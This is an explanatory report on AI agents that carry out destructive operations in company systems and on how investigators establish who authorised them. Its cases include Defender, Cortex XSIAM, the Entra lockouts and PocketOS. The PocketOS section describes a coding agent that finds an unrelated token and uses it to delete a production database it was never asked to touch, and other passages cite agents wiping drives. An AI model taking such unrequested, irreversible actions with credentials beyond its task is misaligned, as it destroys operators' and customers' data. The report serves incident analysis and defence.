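# Destructive operations by AI agents on company systems, and the evidence of who authorised them

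## Destructive operations and the meanings of authorisation

A destructive operation is an action that deletes data from a computer system, removes someone's access to it or makes it unavailable, even if the action can be undone. Administrators have always carried out such operations, such as closing the account of an employee who has left or deleting a test database that nobody needs. Companies now let AI agents do some of this work. An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act in other systems, and like an administrator, it needs passwords, keys or tokens for those systems. When an agent deletes the wrong database or locks out the wrong employee, the company has to establish who or what authorised the operation. Depending on the answer, it may have to restrict a credential's permissions, correct an instruction, question an approver or look for an intruder.

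### From a request to a change in a company's systems

The language model in an agent only produces text. Separate software, the harness, passes the model its instructions, runs the actions the model requests and may ask a person for approval first. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers from a company that sells agents, notes that a harness may run on the user's machine, at a provider or partly in both places, and that it does not by itself confine the agent.

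A tool call is one structured request by an agent to another system, such as "disable account 4711". A credential is the password, key or token that goes with the request and identifies the sender. Programs often have credentials of their own, through a service account, which is an identity that belongs to software instead of a person. An operation then takes roughly this path:

1. A person types a request, or an alert from a monitoring system starts the agent.
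2. The harness sends the model the request, its general instructions and a list of the available tools.
3. The model returns a tool call.
4. The harness compares the call with its own rules and, if they require it, asks a person to approve.
5. The harness attaches a credential and sends the call on.
6. The receiving system checks the credential, looks up what its holder may do, makes the change and writes a log entry.

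The receiving system may be the company's directory, which lists accounts and their access rights. It may be the security console, which the security team uses to monitor and control the company's machines, or a cloud account, where the company rents servers, storage and databases. In each case the call arrives with a credential and a few parameters. The request that started the work and any approval remain in the harness unless someone has built a way to send them with the call.

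### What the operations remove, and what brings it back

An administrator can reverse some destructive operations in seconds but cannot reverse others at all. Four examples cover most of this range. One is endpoint isolation, which cuts a laptop, server or other machine off the network, usually leaving only its link to the security console.

| Operation | What it removes | How people undo it | What may stay lost |
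|---|---|---|---|
| Disabling an account | Access | An administrator enables the account again | Working hours, and automated jobs that failed meanwhile |
| Isolating an endpoint | Connectivity | An operator lifts the isolation from the console | Whatever service the machine provided in that time |
| Deleting a database | Data, sometimes with the server that held it | Engineers restore a backup | Everything written since the last surviving copy |
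| Wiping a device | Data and the working installation | Staff reinstall the system and copy files back | Files that existed only on the device |

A single command can also delete infrastructure, meaning the servers, networks and storage that everything else runs on. In February 2026 a coding agent was working on a migration for DataTalks.Club, an online community for people who work with data. It ran "terraform destroy", a command that removes the cloud resources listed in a file kept by the tool Terraform. The file was out of date, and the command deleted the production (live) database and its automated snapshots. The data was recovered a day later because support staff at AWS, Amazon's cloud division, found a snapshot that AWS held internally. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) compares this case with deletions at Replit and PocketOS and concludes that in all three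 the data was saved by a layer the agent could not reach. Whether a deletion is permanent therefore depends as much on where the copies are as on the command, and the loss can be permanent if one credential gives access to both the database and its backups.

Many individual users have no such layer. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 207 incidents and exploits in which agents damaged or leaked files. Deletion accounted for 39% of them, and some agents wiped entire drives. Among the reports that made clear whether the user recovered the files, 23% of users had lost everything affected and another 17% had lost part of it. Those shares are probably too high, since people have more reason to write about files they could not recover. The closest case to a wiped company device in the public record is a user's complaint cited in *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev,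 2026). The user reported that Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code deleted large parts of a Windows C: drive during a session left unattended for about 40 minutes.

### Four things people mean by "authorised"

The online glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists more than a dozen definitions of *authorization*. They include a permission that a system entity holds, the act of granting that permission, a senior official's decision to let a system operate, and the check that a requested action has approval. Two people using different definitions can therefore disagree about whether an agent had authorisation and both be right.

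It helps to distinguish four facts about an agent's operation. Technical permission is what a credential lets its holder do, whether or not anyone wanted it done. An instruction is a direction to the agent, from a person or another source, to do or not to do something. An approval is a named person's decision to allow a particular operation before it runs. Standing authority is permission given in advance for a class of operations under stated conditions, without approval of each one.

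Suppose a security agent works through a service account named svc-secops, and account 4711 belongs to the head of payroll. An operation against 4711 can have any of the four without the other three:

- The credential can disable every account in the directory. The agent disables 4711 while tidying a list of unused accounts that nobody had asked it to touch. It had technical permission and nothing else.
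- An analyst types "disable 4711", but the credential can only read the directory, and the call fails. There was an instruction, with no rule behind it and no approval.
- The agent proposes the step unprompted and a manager clicks "approve". The directory rejects the call because an administrator had withdrawn the permission an hour earlier.
- A written policy lets the agent disable any account whose password has leaked, and the password for 4711 has. Nobody ever gave svc-secops the necessary role, so this call fails too.

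Three of the four attempts fail because they lack technical permission. An operation that succeeds almost always had that permission, because the receiving system checks for it. Technical permission is therefore the easiest of the four kinds of authorisation to prove and the least informative.

OpenAI gives a business example of the same gap. An agent that processes invoices finds that the subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and tries to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. Even if the vendor is on the permitted list and the amount is within the limit, renewal falls outside the task because it commits the company to a contract. The payment system cannot detect this from the vendor and the amount.

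Researchers make similar distinctions in slightly different terms. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) defines authority as all the resources a user or agent may reach and all the effects it may produce, and a permission as one allowed operation within a policy. The survey also describes a grant, by which a user delegates part of their authority to an agent for a task. It warns that permission at one boundary does not carry over to the next. For example, an agent that may read a document does not necessarily have authority to send it to anyone.

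Standing authority is the hardest of the four to establish afterwards, because its limits are set by policy and policies change. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a formal version in which every type of action is permitted, prohibited or unspecified, and a consequential action that the policy leaves unspecified is outside the agent's authority. An agent can also lose authority while it is running. For example, a downgrade might leave it with the right to analyse and recommend but not to execute. An investigator would need the policy as it stood at the time of the operation, which may differ from later versions.

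Agents read emails, web pages and files as they work, and text in any of these can steer an agent as directly as a user's request. So an instruction in the agent's input is evidence of authority only if it came from someone who had the authority to give it.

### What one log line leaves open

A directory might record an operation like this: "account disabled by svc-secops at 02:14". The line is an independent record, because it comes from a system whose log the agent cannot alter. It establishes that the operation took place, when, and with which credential. It also implies technical permission, since the directory accepted the call. Four questions remain:

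- Which agent was it? Several agents may share svc-secops, and so may a scheduled script or an engineer who has the password.
- On whose request did it act? An analyst, an automatic alert, another agent or a sentence in a malicious email could have started the work.
- Under which rule? The company may have a policy for leaked passwords and another for suspicious logins, with different conditions, or no policy that fits.
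- Who approved it? Perhaps nobody had to. If somebody did, the click happened in the harness, and the directory received only the call that followed.

OpenAI poses the question for executives as "under whose authority did the agent perform this work?" Its guide advises companies to record at least who or what started the task, the agent's identity, the relevant policy, the action and its destination, any approvals and enforcement decisions, and the effect. Much of this exists only in the agent log, the record that the agent or its harness writes, so responders have to match that log with the directory's log. They can do this reliably if each system copies a shared value, called a correlation identifier, into its own entry, but otherwise they have to compare timestamps.

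### Incident response under the NIST guidance

The people who ask these questions usually belong to an incident-response team, whose job is to find, stop and repair security incidents. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), published by NIST as SP 800-61r3, sets out the US government's guidance for such teams. It groups the work under six functions. Govern, Identify and Protect cover preparation, which means setting policy, understanding the risks and putting safeguards in place. Detect covers finding and analysing possible attacks, Respond covers acting on them, and Recover covers restoring what they damaged. The previous edition, from 2012, described a cycle of four phases in which teams drew lessons at the end. The new edition has teams feed lessons back at any point, because recovery now often takes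 weeks or months.

Within Respond, the team works out the sequence of events and the root cause, keeps the incident from spreading (containment), and removes what the attacker left behind (eradication). Nelson and colleagues list disabling breached accounts under eradication, although in practice it often serves as containment too.

The text says that organisations should have an incident-response policy, and that most such policies set out who is responsible for what, including "which roles have the authority to confiscate, disconnect, or shut down technology assets". This describes what policies usually contain, not who should hold that authority. The text adds that senior leadership may make the decision on drastic steps such as shutting down a critical service, and that a contract with an outside security provider should define the provider's authority to act on the organisation's behalf.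 A company that lets an agent isolate machines also has to define the agent's authority, because a policy that names only human roles leaves it unclear.

Automated containment is older than AI agents. The guidance suggests that organisations consider letting security products automatically quarantine malware or move a compromised machine to an isolated network, which amounts to approving a class of operations in advance. It labels this suggestion a "consideration". It uses a stronger label, "recommendation", for its advice that human responders should be able to choose containment steps manually.

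Nelson and colleagues use a statutory definition of an incident: an event that jeopardises information or a system "without lawful authority", or that violates or threatens to violate the law or the organisation's own security rules. Each of their examples involves an attacker. A mistaken deletion by a company's own agent is harder to classify. If the agent stayed within its standing authority and broke no rule, the deletion caused an outage but arguably was not a security incident. A team may therefore have to form a first view on whether the agent had authority before it knows which process applies.

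Responders who work with AI systems think the established process still works, but with difficulty. NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists*, the programme for a May 2026 workshop, includes abstracts by three of them, all employed by companies that sell security or cloud services. Kyriakos Lambros of Zenity argued that containment has to act on what an agent is authorised to do, whereas responders used to think in terms of network segments. James Perry of CrowdStrike described AI infrastructure as short-lived and often unlogged. Robert Saul of AWS described the same planning cycle, but with new assets and some awkward choices, such as whether to kill an agent in the middle of a job. OpenAI notes that killing it may not be enough, because a token the agent has already obtained can stay valid after the task ends, and revoking the token does not stop work already under way.

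### How often it happens

Nobody has a reliable rate for destructive operations by AI agents. The survey figures come largely from the trade press, and none concerns destructive operations alone. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) takes its headline figure from a survey by the analyst firm EMA. Radar Digital's *Only 17.5% can stop AI agents, survey says* covers a survey by Salt Security, which sells protection for software interfaces. In that survey, 49.8% reported or suspected unauthorised operations by agents, though many of them may only have suspected it, and 12.5% fully tracked what their agents did. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 70% of organisations let agents act without human sign-off and that 49% can audit every agent action. The 49% and 12.5% figures are hard to reconcile unless being able to audit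 an action is a much looser standard than tracking it.

Counts of public reports give more detail about what went wrong. Halamish and Tokarev, who work for the data-security vendor Cyera, gathered 7,246 public records from September 2023 to May 2026, sorted them with an AI model and reviewed the results by hand. They verified 344 cases relevant to companies, 188 of which involved no outside attacker. Their breakdown by type includes 65 deletions and 30 disruptions of services or physical systems, but its categories add up to 218, which matches neither total. They found only 27 cases between January and November 2025 and a steep rise from December, which they link to the spread of coding agents. Wider use would produce such a rise even if each agent had become safer.

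*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) draws on a narrower source, the public GitHub issue pages where developers report faults. It found data loss in 31.1% and system degradation in 75.1% of 547 hand-graded issues about coding agents. People seldom file an issue about a session that went well, so these percentages don't measure how common such failures are across all sessions.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful of the counts and the most cautious about its own numbers. The researchers searched 17 kinds of source, merged duplicates and kept 487 records, each with a supporting quotation. Their employer, Anaconda, sells agent-security products, which they declare as a conflict of interest. In 92 records something failed with no adversary involved, and in 87 of those somebody suffered real harm. The researchers warn against reading these counts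 as failure rates, since the registry samples what people chose to disclose. They could not analyse how much authority the agents held or whether anyone could reverse the damage, because the public sources contained too little about either. The agent's level of tool access is unknown for all 487 records.

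## Security agents that disable accounts and isolate machines

Some companies buy security products to carry out destructive operations, such as disabling an account or isolating a laptop during an attack, so a loss of access does not by itself show that anything went wrong. Investigators have to find out whether the company had given the product standing authority for that operation, and whether the conditions of that authority were met at the time.

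Automatic attack disruption, a function of Microsoft's security suite Defender, uses a pipeline of detection models and a fixed set of response actions. Agentic Response, a preview feature of Palo Alto Networks' security platform Cortex XSIAM, instead starts an AI agent that plans its own steps and calls tools.

### From an alert to an isolated laptop

Microsoft describes attack disruption in three stages. Defender combines signals from machines, accounts, email and cloud applications into a single incident, identifies the accounts and machines that the attacker controls, and then acts on them. The models behind this include small language models, but they serve to improve detection and precision, and Microsoft does not describe an agent that plans its own tool calls. The main actions differ in what they block and where:

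- Disabling a user suspends the account in the company's directory. That may be Active Directory, which usually runs on the company's own servers, Microsoft's cloud directory Entra ID, or both.
- Containing a user leaves the account enabled in the directory but blocks its use on machines that Defender protects.
- Containing a device blocks communication with a suspicious machine.
- Isolating a device means endpoint isolation of a compromised machine, for a limited time.

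Microsoft has published a timeline from QNET, a direct-selling company where a user had opened a malicious file:

| Time | Event | Seconds since the first alert |
|---|---|---|
| 09:23:20 | Two detection engines raise alerts about code launched through a legitimate Windows utility | 0 |
| 09:25:02 | Defender correlates the alerts and selects isolation | 102 |
| 09:25:16 | The isolation procedure starts | 116 |
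| 09:25:28 | The machine is off the network | 128 |

QNET's security team took no action during those 128 seconds. QNET had decided earlier to run Defender with attack disruption enabled. The timeline comes from the vendor's own success story, so it is good evidence of the order of the steps but weaker evidence of how often they go this well.

Microsoft says its containment decisions have a precision of 99% or higher, meaning the share of detections that correspond to a real attack. At 99%, one containment in a hundred would hit something legitimate. Microsoft calculates the figure from its own production data and classifies the cases itself. It runs new detectors in audit mode, without letting them act, before it releases them widely.

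Customers can change how much Defender does automatically, but the names of the settings are misleading. According to Microsoft's configuration guide, administrators choose an automation level for each group of devices. Under "Semi automation", some ordinary clean-up actions wait for approval, but attack disruption goes ahead without it. Administrators can exempt a group from automatic containment only by choosing "no automated response", which Microsoft discourages. An investigator therefore cannot conclude that somebody approved a laptop's isolation just because the laptop was in a semi-automated group.

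### An AI agent started by a rule

At Palo Alto Networks the customer writes the rule that sets the agent to work. A run goes like this:

1. A user writes an automation rule with a condition, an agent and a prompt. In an example from Palo Alto Networks, the condition is that an issue has critical severity. The user needs two separate permissions to create such a rule.
2. When a matching issue appears, the platform starts the agent with the prompt and basic details of the issue.
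3. The agent makes a plan and runs the actions that the customer has assigned to it.
4. If the plan includes an action marked as sensitive, the agent pauses and the platform asks for approval.
5. A user approves or declines, and the agent continues accordingly.

Palo Alto Networks' *Agentic Response (Preview)* describes the pause for approval as the way a customer keeps a human in the loop. The pause depends on the action being marked "sensitive". The company's *Manage actions* lists isolating an endpoint and revoking a user's access among the operations for which approval is particularly important, yet customers can change the built-in actions from sensitive to non-sensitive. After that change, the same agent following the same rule can isolate a machine without anyone's approval. An investigator therefore has to recover the action's sensitivity setting as it stood at the time, along with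 the rest of the policy.

The permissions also vary within a single run. According to Palo Alto Networks' *Agentic Assistant security*, an agent started by a rule runs with administrator permissions, but only for its assigned actions. If an analyst then sends a follow-up message in the conversation attached to the issue, the resulting actions run with that analyst's permissions. Anyone with the "Interact with agents" permission can approve a sensitive action, even if they are not responsible for the machine concerned.

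An automation rule in a Palo Alto Networks product can isolate an endpoint without a language model whenever an alert matches the rule's conditions. Other vendors sell agents with less human involvement. SecurityInfoWatch's *Blackpoint Cyber Launches AI SOC Agent for Autonomous Identity Threat Response* (2026) reports the July launch of one that autonomously contains "high-confidence" threats to Microsoft 365 and Google accounts.

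### What the action histories record about who decided

Defender keeps several histories of actions. In an incident's activities list, Microsoft fills the "Performed by" field with "AttackDisruption" for automatic containment. A second view, which Microsoft's *The Action center* describes as an audit log, has a column that separates manual from automated actions. Other vendors use similar labels. Barracuda's *Viewing records of ATR actions for Microsoft Defender XDR* lists the user as "xdr.automation" for automated isolation and names the person for manual isolation.

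| Record | After an automatic operation | After a person's operation |
|---|---|---|
| Defender's Action center | A source such as "Automated device action" | A source such as "Manual device action" |
| Active Directory, default setup | The domain controller's LocalSystem account | The same, if the person used Defender |
| Cortex XSIAM action log | The user "Agentic Response", with no role | For a follow-up message, the sender's name and role |
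| Barracuda XDR audit log | The user "xdr.automation" | The person's name |

The Active Directory entry is the weakest of these as evidence of who decided to disable an account. By default, Defender disables users through LocalSystem, the built-in system account on the domain controller (the server that runs the directory), whether attack disruption or an analyst triggered the action. Microsoft offers customers a query that finds accounts disabled this way, and notes that the results include manual cases. The independent record therefore confirms that the account lost access, but only Defender's own history shows whether the software or a person made the decision.

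For accounts that exist only in Entra ID, Defender works through an application named "Microsoft Defender for Identity". In older customer environments, the application may appear as "Radius Aad Syncer", which doesn't mention Defender. It can also be unclear which Defender function disabled an account. In a Microsoft forum thread, *AIR (Automated Investigation and Response) disables user in Active Directory*, an administrator attributed a disabled account to AIR, and someone replied that it sounded more like attack disruption.

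The label "AttackDisruption" covers two kinds of decision. One is containment of an account that has taken part in an attack. The other is predictive shielding, which Microsoft designed to restrict accounts whose credentials an attacker has probably stolen, before anyone sees them misused. An account under this label may therefore have had no suspicious activity.

Palo Alto Networks records more about the instruction. Its log includes the model, the inputs, the acting agent and the prompt from the rule. Its description of the log does not mention who wrote the rule or which version was in force. Neither company's documentation describes a log entry that names the person who gave the standing authority for an automatic operation, so an investigator has to look for that person in the settings history, if one exists.

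### The argument for deciding in advance

The case for removing the human approver rests on how quickly attackers now work. The FBI's *Countershift 01* is a guidance sheet from a campaign that began on 30 November 2026 and runs until 1 March, according to Sanders (2026), in *FBI launches new plan to protect Americans from cyberattacks*. It gives four figures:

- In some intrusions, attackers went from first targeting an organisation to holding privileged access in under 3 hours.
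- In 2025, criminal intruders took 29 minutes on average to move beyond the first system they reached.
- In the fastest quarter of the intrusions that one firm investigated in 2025, data theft began within 72 minutes.
- Attackers start scanning for a newly announced vulnerability within 15 minutes.

The last three figures come from private firms' reporting, and the 72-minute figure describes the fastest cases, not typical ones. The 15-minute figure matters more for patching than for containment. Still, the 29-minute average leaves little time for a sleeping approver to respond, though more for an analyst who is already watching the console. The figures therefore support automatic containment at night better than around the clock.

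The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) attributes part of attackers' speed to AI. Its 30 November alert, *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), reports numerous US incidents in which attackers used language-model agents to automate stages of an intrusion. The agents use familiar techniques against familiar weaknesses, but let attackers work faster and target more organisations. Microsoft (2026) describes an attack in which Defender acted against five compromised accounts. This blocked thousands of sign-in and access attempts and slowed the attacker considerably, but the attack continued.

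The FBI's remedy is to settle the approvals before the warning arrives. It suggests starting with one essential service, such as a customer portal, and bringing together the person who runs it and the responder who can protect it. They then agree on a written list that the on-call responder can find at any hour. The list has to cover the following:

- **Automatic actions.** The organisation checks which protections act on their own and which only send an alert, and asks its security provider the same question.
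- **Standing authority.** The list states what the on-call responder may do without asking, such as disabling an account or restricting a remote connection.
- **Decisions that stay with the owner.** Anything that could interrupt the essential service remains with the person who has authority over it. That person writes down in advance when they would take it offline, for example if data theft is in progress or safety is at risk.
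- **Alternates.** The list names who decides when the usual approver is out of reach, and who makes the call on taking the service offline if its owner is.
- **Reversal.** A named person undoes each automatic protection. Each one also has a review time, and the organisation decides which protections lapse by themselves and which remain until someone confirms that the danger has passed.

The FBI also wants proof that the list works. In an approved test, an automatic protection has to take effect and notify someone, and the named person has to reverse it. In an exercise, the alternate has to make the decision without reaching the usual approver. Records of these tests would also help an investigator, because they show that the people on the list knew about their authority before the incident.

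CISA advises organisations to designate authorised users to perform "preapproved and tested containment actions" during an incident. This wording leaves an agent's authority unclear, as does a policy that names only human roles. CISA also recommends keeping logs on a separate platform that the security team monitors and protects from tampering.

Small organisations may find the list hard to write. Harry Thomas of the security company Frenos describes a responder at a small water utility who receives an alert at 2 a.m. and has to work out what they can disconnect without stopping the water (Zurier, 2026, *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*). The FBI recommends a simple map of which systems, suppliers and functions depend on the service. It adds that for some industrial systems a restricted mode is safer than a full shutdown. This guidance doesn't help much if nobody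 is on duty to read it, and Thomas wants the government to pay for monitoring that small operators can share.

### The Entra lockouts of April 2025

Mistaken containment can shut out many people at once. On Saturday 19 April 2025, users in many organisations could not sign in because Entra ID, Microsoft's cloud directory, had flagged their passwords as leaked. This was conventional automation, not an AI agent, but the affected administrators faced the same question of who or what had ordered an automatic operation.

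BleepingComputer collected early reports from Reddit. An administrator at a company that manages computer systems for others wrote that about a third of its accounts had been locked. A security-monitoring provider reported receiving over 20,000 notifications from Microsoft overnight. The accounts had strong sign-in protection and showed no signs of intrusion, so many administrators suspected false alarms.

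The suspected cause was an application called MACE Credential Revocation, which had appeared in customers' systems just before the alerts. One administrator said a Microsoft engineer had blamed its rollout. TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts* found that customers were getting different explanations. One was told there was a regional outage, although nobody had reported one.

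*An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025) gives the most detailed first-hand trace. The writer's account was among those blocked, and the audit log recorded two events. At 05:00:42 UTC, an internal Microsoft process created the MACE application in the writer's tenant (a customer's area of Microsoft's cloud). At 05:01, the application changed the date from which the account's refresh tokens counted as valid. A refresh token lets a device stay signed in without asking for the password again, so the change forced a new sign-in. Microsoft's service health dashboard showed no problem.

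According to the explanation Microsoft's support staff sent to customers, the company had discovered a day earlier, on Friday 18 April, that its internal logs contained some users' short-lived refresh tokens. The logs should have held only information about the tokens. Microsoft corrected the logging and invalidated the tokens as a precaution. In doing so it "inadvertently generated alerts" that the users' credentials might be compromised. Microsoft said it had no indication that anyone had gained unauthorised access to the tokens.

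The statement does not mention MACE, but it is consistent with the audit log. The log shows the date on refresh tokens being reset, as would be expected in an invalidation, by the application that administrators had blamed. They had probably identified the mechanism correctly but not the reason for it. Petri's *Microsoft Entra ID MACE Credential Revocation Tool Triggers Mass Account Lockouts* combined the two accounts, naming the new application as the cause while also quoting the statement about token logging.

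It took about two days to attribute the lockouts. The writer was locked out early on Saturday, and the article with Microsoft's explanation appeared on Monday 21 April. Microsoft dated the alerts to 20 April between 04:00 and 09:00 UTC, but the audit log and the first news reports put the lockouts on 19 April. The hours match, so Microsoft's date is most likely a mistake. Customers could see the operation, the application and when it arrived, to the second, but only Microsoft knew that its staff had ordered an invalidation the day before.

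Microsoft had authorised the invalidation of tokens but says it did not intend the alerts. Some of the lockouts may also have involved customers' own rules. One administrator received an error code for conditional access, the Entra feature that lets a company set the conditions for signing in. A rule that blocks high-risk users would have worked as written, but in response to a false alert.

The product documentation, government guidance and press reports discussed above describe no comparable case involving an AI agent. Companies have little reason to publish a wrongful lockout that they reversed within the hour, so the lack of published cases is weak evidence of how often such lockouts happen. Researchers have shown more interest in deliberate abuse. CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026) reports that the SANS Institute, a security training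 and research organisation, warned that an attacker could, under certain conditions, use Defender's automatic response to disable every user account.

### When access actually ends

A record that an account is disabled does not prove that its user has lost access. After a sign-in, the user's device holds tokens that stand in for the password. CrowdStrike's *Bolster Microsoft Entra ID Protection with Falcon Identity Protection* distinguishes a long-lived token, which the device uses to request others, from short-lived access tokens, which each give access to one particular resource. Applications may also keep their own sessions, which Microsoft treats separately from the sign-in session with Entra ID. Disabling the account stops new sign-ins, but an application that has already let the user in may keep accepting requests until its session or token expires, or until it checks with the directory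 again.

Suppose the directory disables account 4711 at 02:14 while someone is signed in to the payroll application. The application accepts a request from that session at 02:41 and rejects the next one at 02:58, so access ended between those times. An investigator with only the directory's log would put the end of access at 02:14, up to 44 minutes too early. If the user was an intruder, the security team has to examine everything done in the session after 02:14. If the user was the head of payroll, locked out by mistake, their work was interrupted later than the directory's log indicates.

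To establish the time more precisely, responders need a record of each step that removes access. The FBI advises finding out in advance who can block new sign-ins, who can revoke tokens, who can disable service account credentials and who can end sessions inside the application. It proposes a test that involves opening a session with a practice account, disabling the account, and checking that both a new sign-in and the old session fail. Responders should also check service accounts and other non-human credentials, because an attacker or an agent may hold a token that does not depend on the disabled account.

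Access can also return without anyone deciding to restore it. Some companies run a script that regularly enables the accounts of all current employees, and Microsoft warns that such a script could reactivate an account that Defender has just disabled. Isolation can end automatically too, so Defender's list of activities shows whether each containment is still active, but the Action center does not.

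### What a standing authority has to record

For a rule to serve as evidence later, it needs five items. The entries below are an invented example for the service account svc-secops, which may disable accounts with leaked passwords:

| Item | Example entry | What an investigator can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Head of identity security, or the duty manager if the head is out of reach | Who gave the authority and could withdraw it |
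| Version | Version 7, in force since 3 March at 09:00 UTC | Which text applied at 02:14 |
| Conditions | A leaked password matches the current one, confirmed by a second source | Whether the facts satisfied the rule |
| Limits | Disable only, at most ten accounts an hour, never the emergency administrator accounts | Whether the operation went too far |
| Expiry | Lapses on 1 June unless the owner renews it | Whether the authority still existed |

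Recording a rule's conditions is of little use without also recording the facts that met them. During the Entra lockouts, the label on the alert would have satisfied a rule for leaked credentials, although no password had leaked. The log should therefore keep the alert, its source and its time together with the operation, so that an investigator can tell whether the rule was bad or the information was wrong.

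Action limits reduce the damage as well as helping the investigation. Palo Alto Networks mentions that people who manage automation rules configure them. With a limit of ten accounts an hour, a false alert about a third of the workforce would have locked out ten people before somebody had to review it. But an attacker who controls more than ten accounts keeps the rest for longer, so the owner has to choose the limit deliberately and record the reason.

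Each version of a rule has to cover the related settings, including the agent's prompt, its assigned actions and which of them require approval. The rule and each operation under it need separate expiry times. For example, the authority to isolate machines might last until June, while each isolation ends after a few hours unless a person extends it. The FBI recommends keeping sign-in and administrative logs for at least 90 days. A company should keep old versions of its rules for at least as long, somewhere the agent cannot change them, and each log entry should include the version number of the rule that authorised the action.

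## PocketOS: a production database deleted with a valid token

On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental firms to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. Unlike the security agents, this one was doing routine work in a test environment. The deletion succeeded because the request carried a valid token for Railway, the company that hosted the database.

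Both companies have published first-hand accounts. Crane, the founder, posted *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* on X the next day. Abdelwahab gave Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* on 28 April. Crane had already contacted lawyers and Railway had a product to defend, so the points on which the two accounts agree are the most reliable.

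### The deletion request

The agent was Cursor, a coding tool from the company of the same name, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was working in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes. The two accounts give this sequence:

1. The agent hit what Crane calls a credential mismatch, meaning that some login details did not fit. He doesn't specify which.
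2. It set out to solve the problem by deleting a volume, which is a virtual disk on Railway's servers.
3. It looked for a token and found one on the user's machine, in a file that had nothing to do with the task.
4. It sent one request to Railway's API, the interface through which programs give Railway commands. The request named a volume by its identifier and asked Railway to delete it.
5. Railway accepted the token and deleted the volume, which held the production database.

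Crane says the deletion took nine seconds. He gives no times for the earlier steps, so it is unclear how long the agent spent looking for a token. According to ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants, Crane was monitoring the agent at the time and could do nothing about it. His post doesn't mention this.

Some later retellings name the wrong credential. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, writes that the agent found an AWS key and used it to reach the database. Crane and Abdelwahab both print the command, which was sent to Railway's address with a Railway token, so the credential was not an AWS key. The agent asked Railway, the hosting company, to delete the disk that held the database. This didn't require logging in, so any permissions inside the database made no difference.

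### The backups and the recovery

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Friday 24 April, afternoon | The agent deletes the volume |
| Within 10 minutes | Crane alerts Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, publicly on X |
| Saturday 25 April | Rental customers arrive to collect cars, and the firms have no record of them. PocketOS restores a backup that is three months old |
| More than 30 hours after the deletion | Crane posts his account. Railway still can't tell him whether it can recover the rest |
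| Sunday 26 April | Crane announces that Railway has recovered the data |
| Tuesday 28 April | Railway publishes its account |

Railway stored a volume's backups in the volume itself, and Crane quotes its documentation: "wiping a volume deletes all backups". He therefore believed that all data added since the three-month-old copy was lost. He spent Saturday helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers had no account in the restored database, although the payment company Stripe was still billing them.

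Abdelwahab instead says that the deletion cascaded to the backups and made them "look unavailable" in Railway's interface. Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site, whether or not a customer has set up backups. Railway has not specified which copy its staff used. Either way, Railway could still reach data that PocketOS could not, so what PocketOS saw in the interface was poor evidence of permanent loss.

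Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Cooper said his team restored the backups 30 minutes after connecting with Crane. Most of the outage therefore seems to have been spent reaching someone who could order the recovery. Crane's accounts leave it unclear when Cooper learned of the problem. Crane quotes a reply from Cooper to the first alert, complains in the same post that Cooper had not responded publicly, and later told ABC News that Cooper acted "the moment he found out".

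A single token was enough to delete the database and remove the customer's own access to recent backups. To recover from a deletion like this, a company needs a recent copy, preferably with a different provider, protected by a different credential that the agent cannot read.

### Why a token for web addresses could delete a disk

Crane had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses at which customers reach a service. He writes that PocketOS had no idea it could also delete volumes, and that Railway gave no warning when he created it. According to Abdelwahab, the token had account scope, the widest of the options that Railway offered:

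- An account token reaches everything in the account, across all its workspaces.
- A workspace token reaches a single workspace.
- A project token reaches a single project, and its creator can narrow it to one environment, such as staging.
- OAuth, a standard for letting an outside application act for a user, gives the application particular permissions that the user has agreed to.

This contradicts Crane's claim that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning unlimited. But he has a point about operations, because the three token types, as Abdelwahab describes them, differ in which parts of an account they reach, not in what they can do there. A project token for production could probably have deleted the production volume too. A token for staging alone would have prevented the deletion, but PocketOS could not have used it to manage production domains. On Railway's forum, sungkhum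 asked in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?* whether the company would fix the weaknesses, and people in the discussion wanted more narrowly scoped keys.

The API did not require confirmation because Railway had built it for programs. Abdelwahab explains that it makes the change an authenticated caller requests, and that scripts for testing and releasing software rely on this. Such scripts run with no one present to confirm a change. In Railway's dashboard, the website where people manage their projects, the same deletion took effect only after 48 hours, and the user could undo it until then. Cooper called the API route a "legacy endpoint" that lacked this delay.

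Delaying a deletion protects against automated callers better than a confirmation prompt does, because an agent can answer an ordinary prompt itself. The delay only helps if somebody notices in time, but Crane noticed within ten minutes.

### Which kinds of authorisation covered the deletion

| Kind | Did it cover the deletion? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Technical permission | Yes | Railway confirms that it authenticated the request and that the token had account scope |
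| Instruction | No, according to Crane | His description of the task, without the wording of the request |
| Approval | None reported | Railway's API asked for none. The agent log would show whether Cursor did |
| Standing authority | None reported | Crane's statement that he made the token for domains |

Only the technical permission has support from both companies' systems. Abdelwahab agrees that nobody told the agent to delete a database, but Railway received only the API request and could not see the conversation in Cursor, so this adds little to Crane's word. When Crane questioned the agent, it also wrote that he had never asked for a deletion. The model composed that explanation after the event, so the explanation is weaker evidence than the original request would be.

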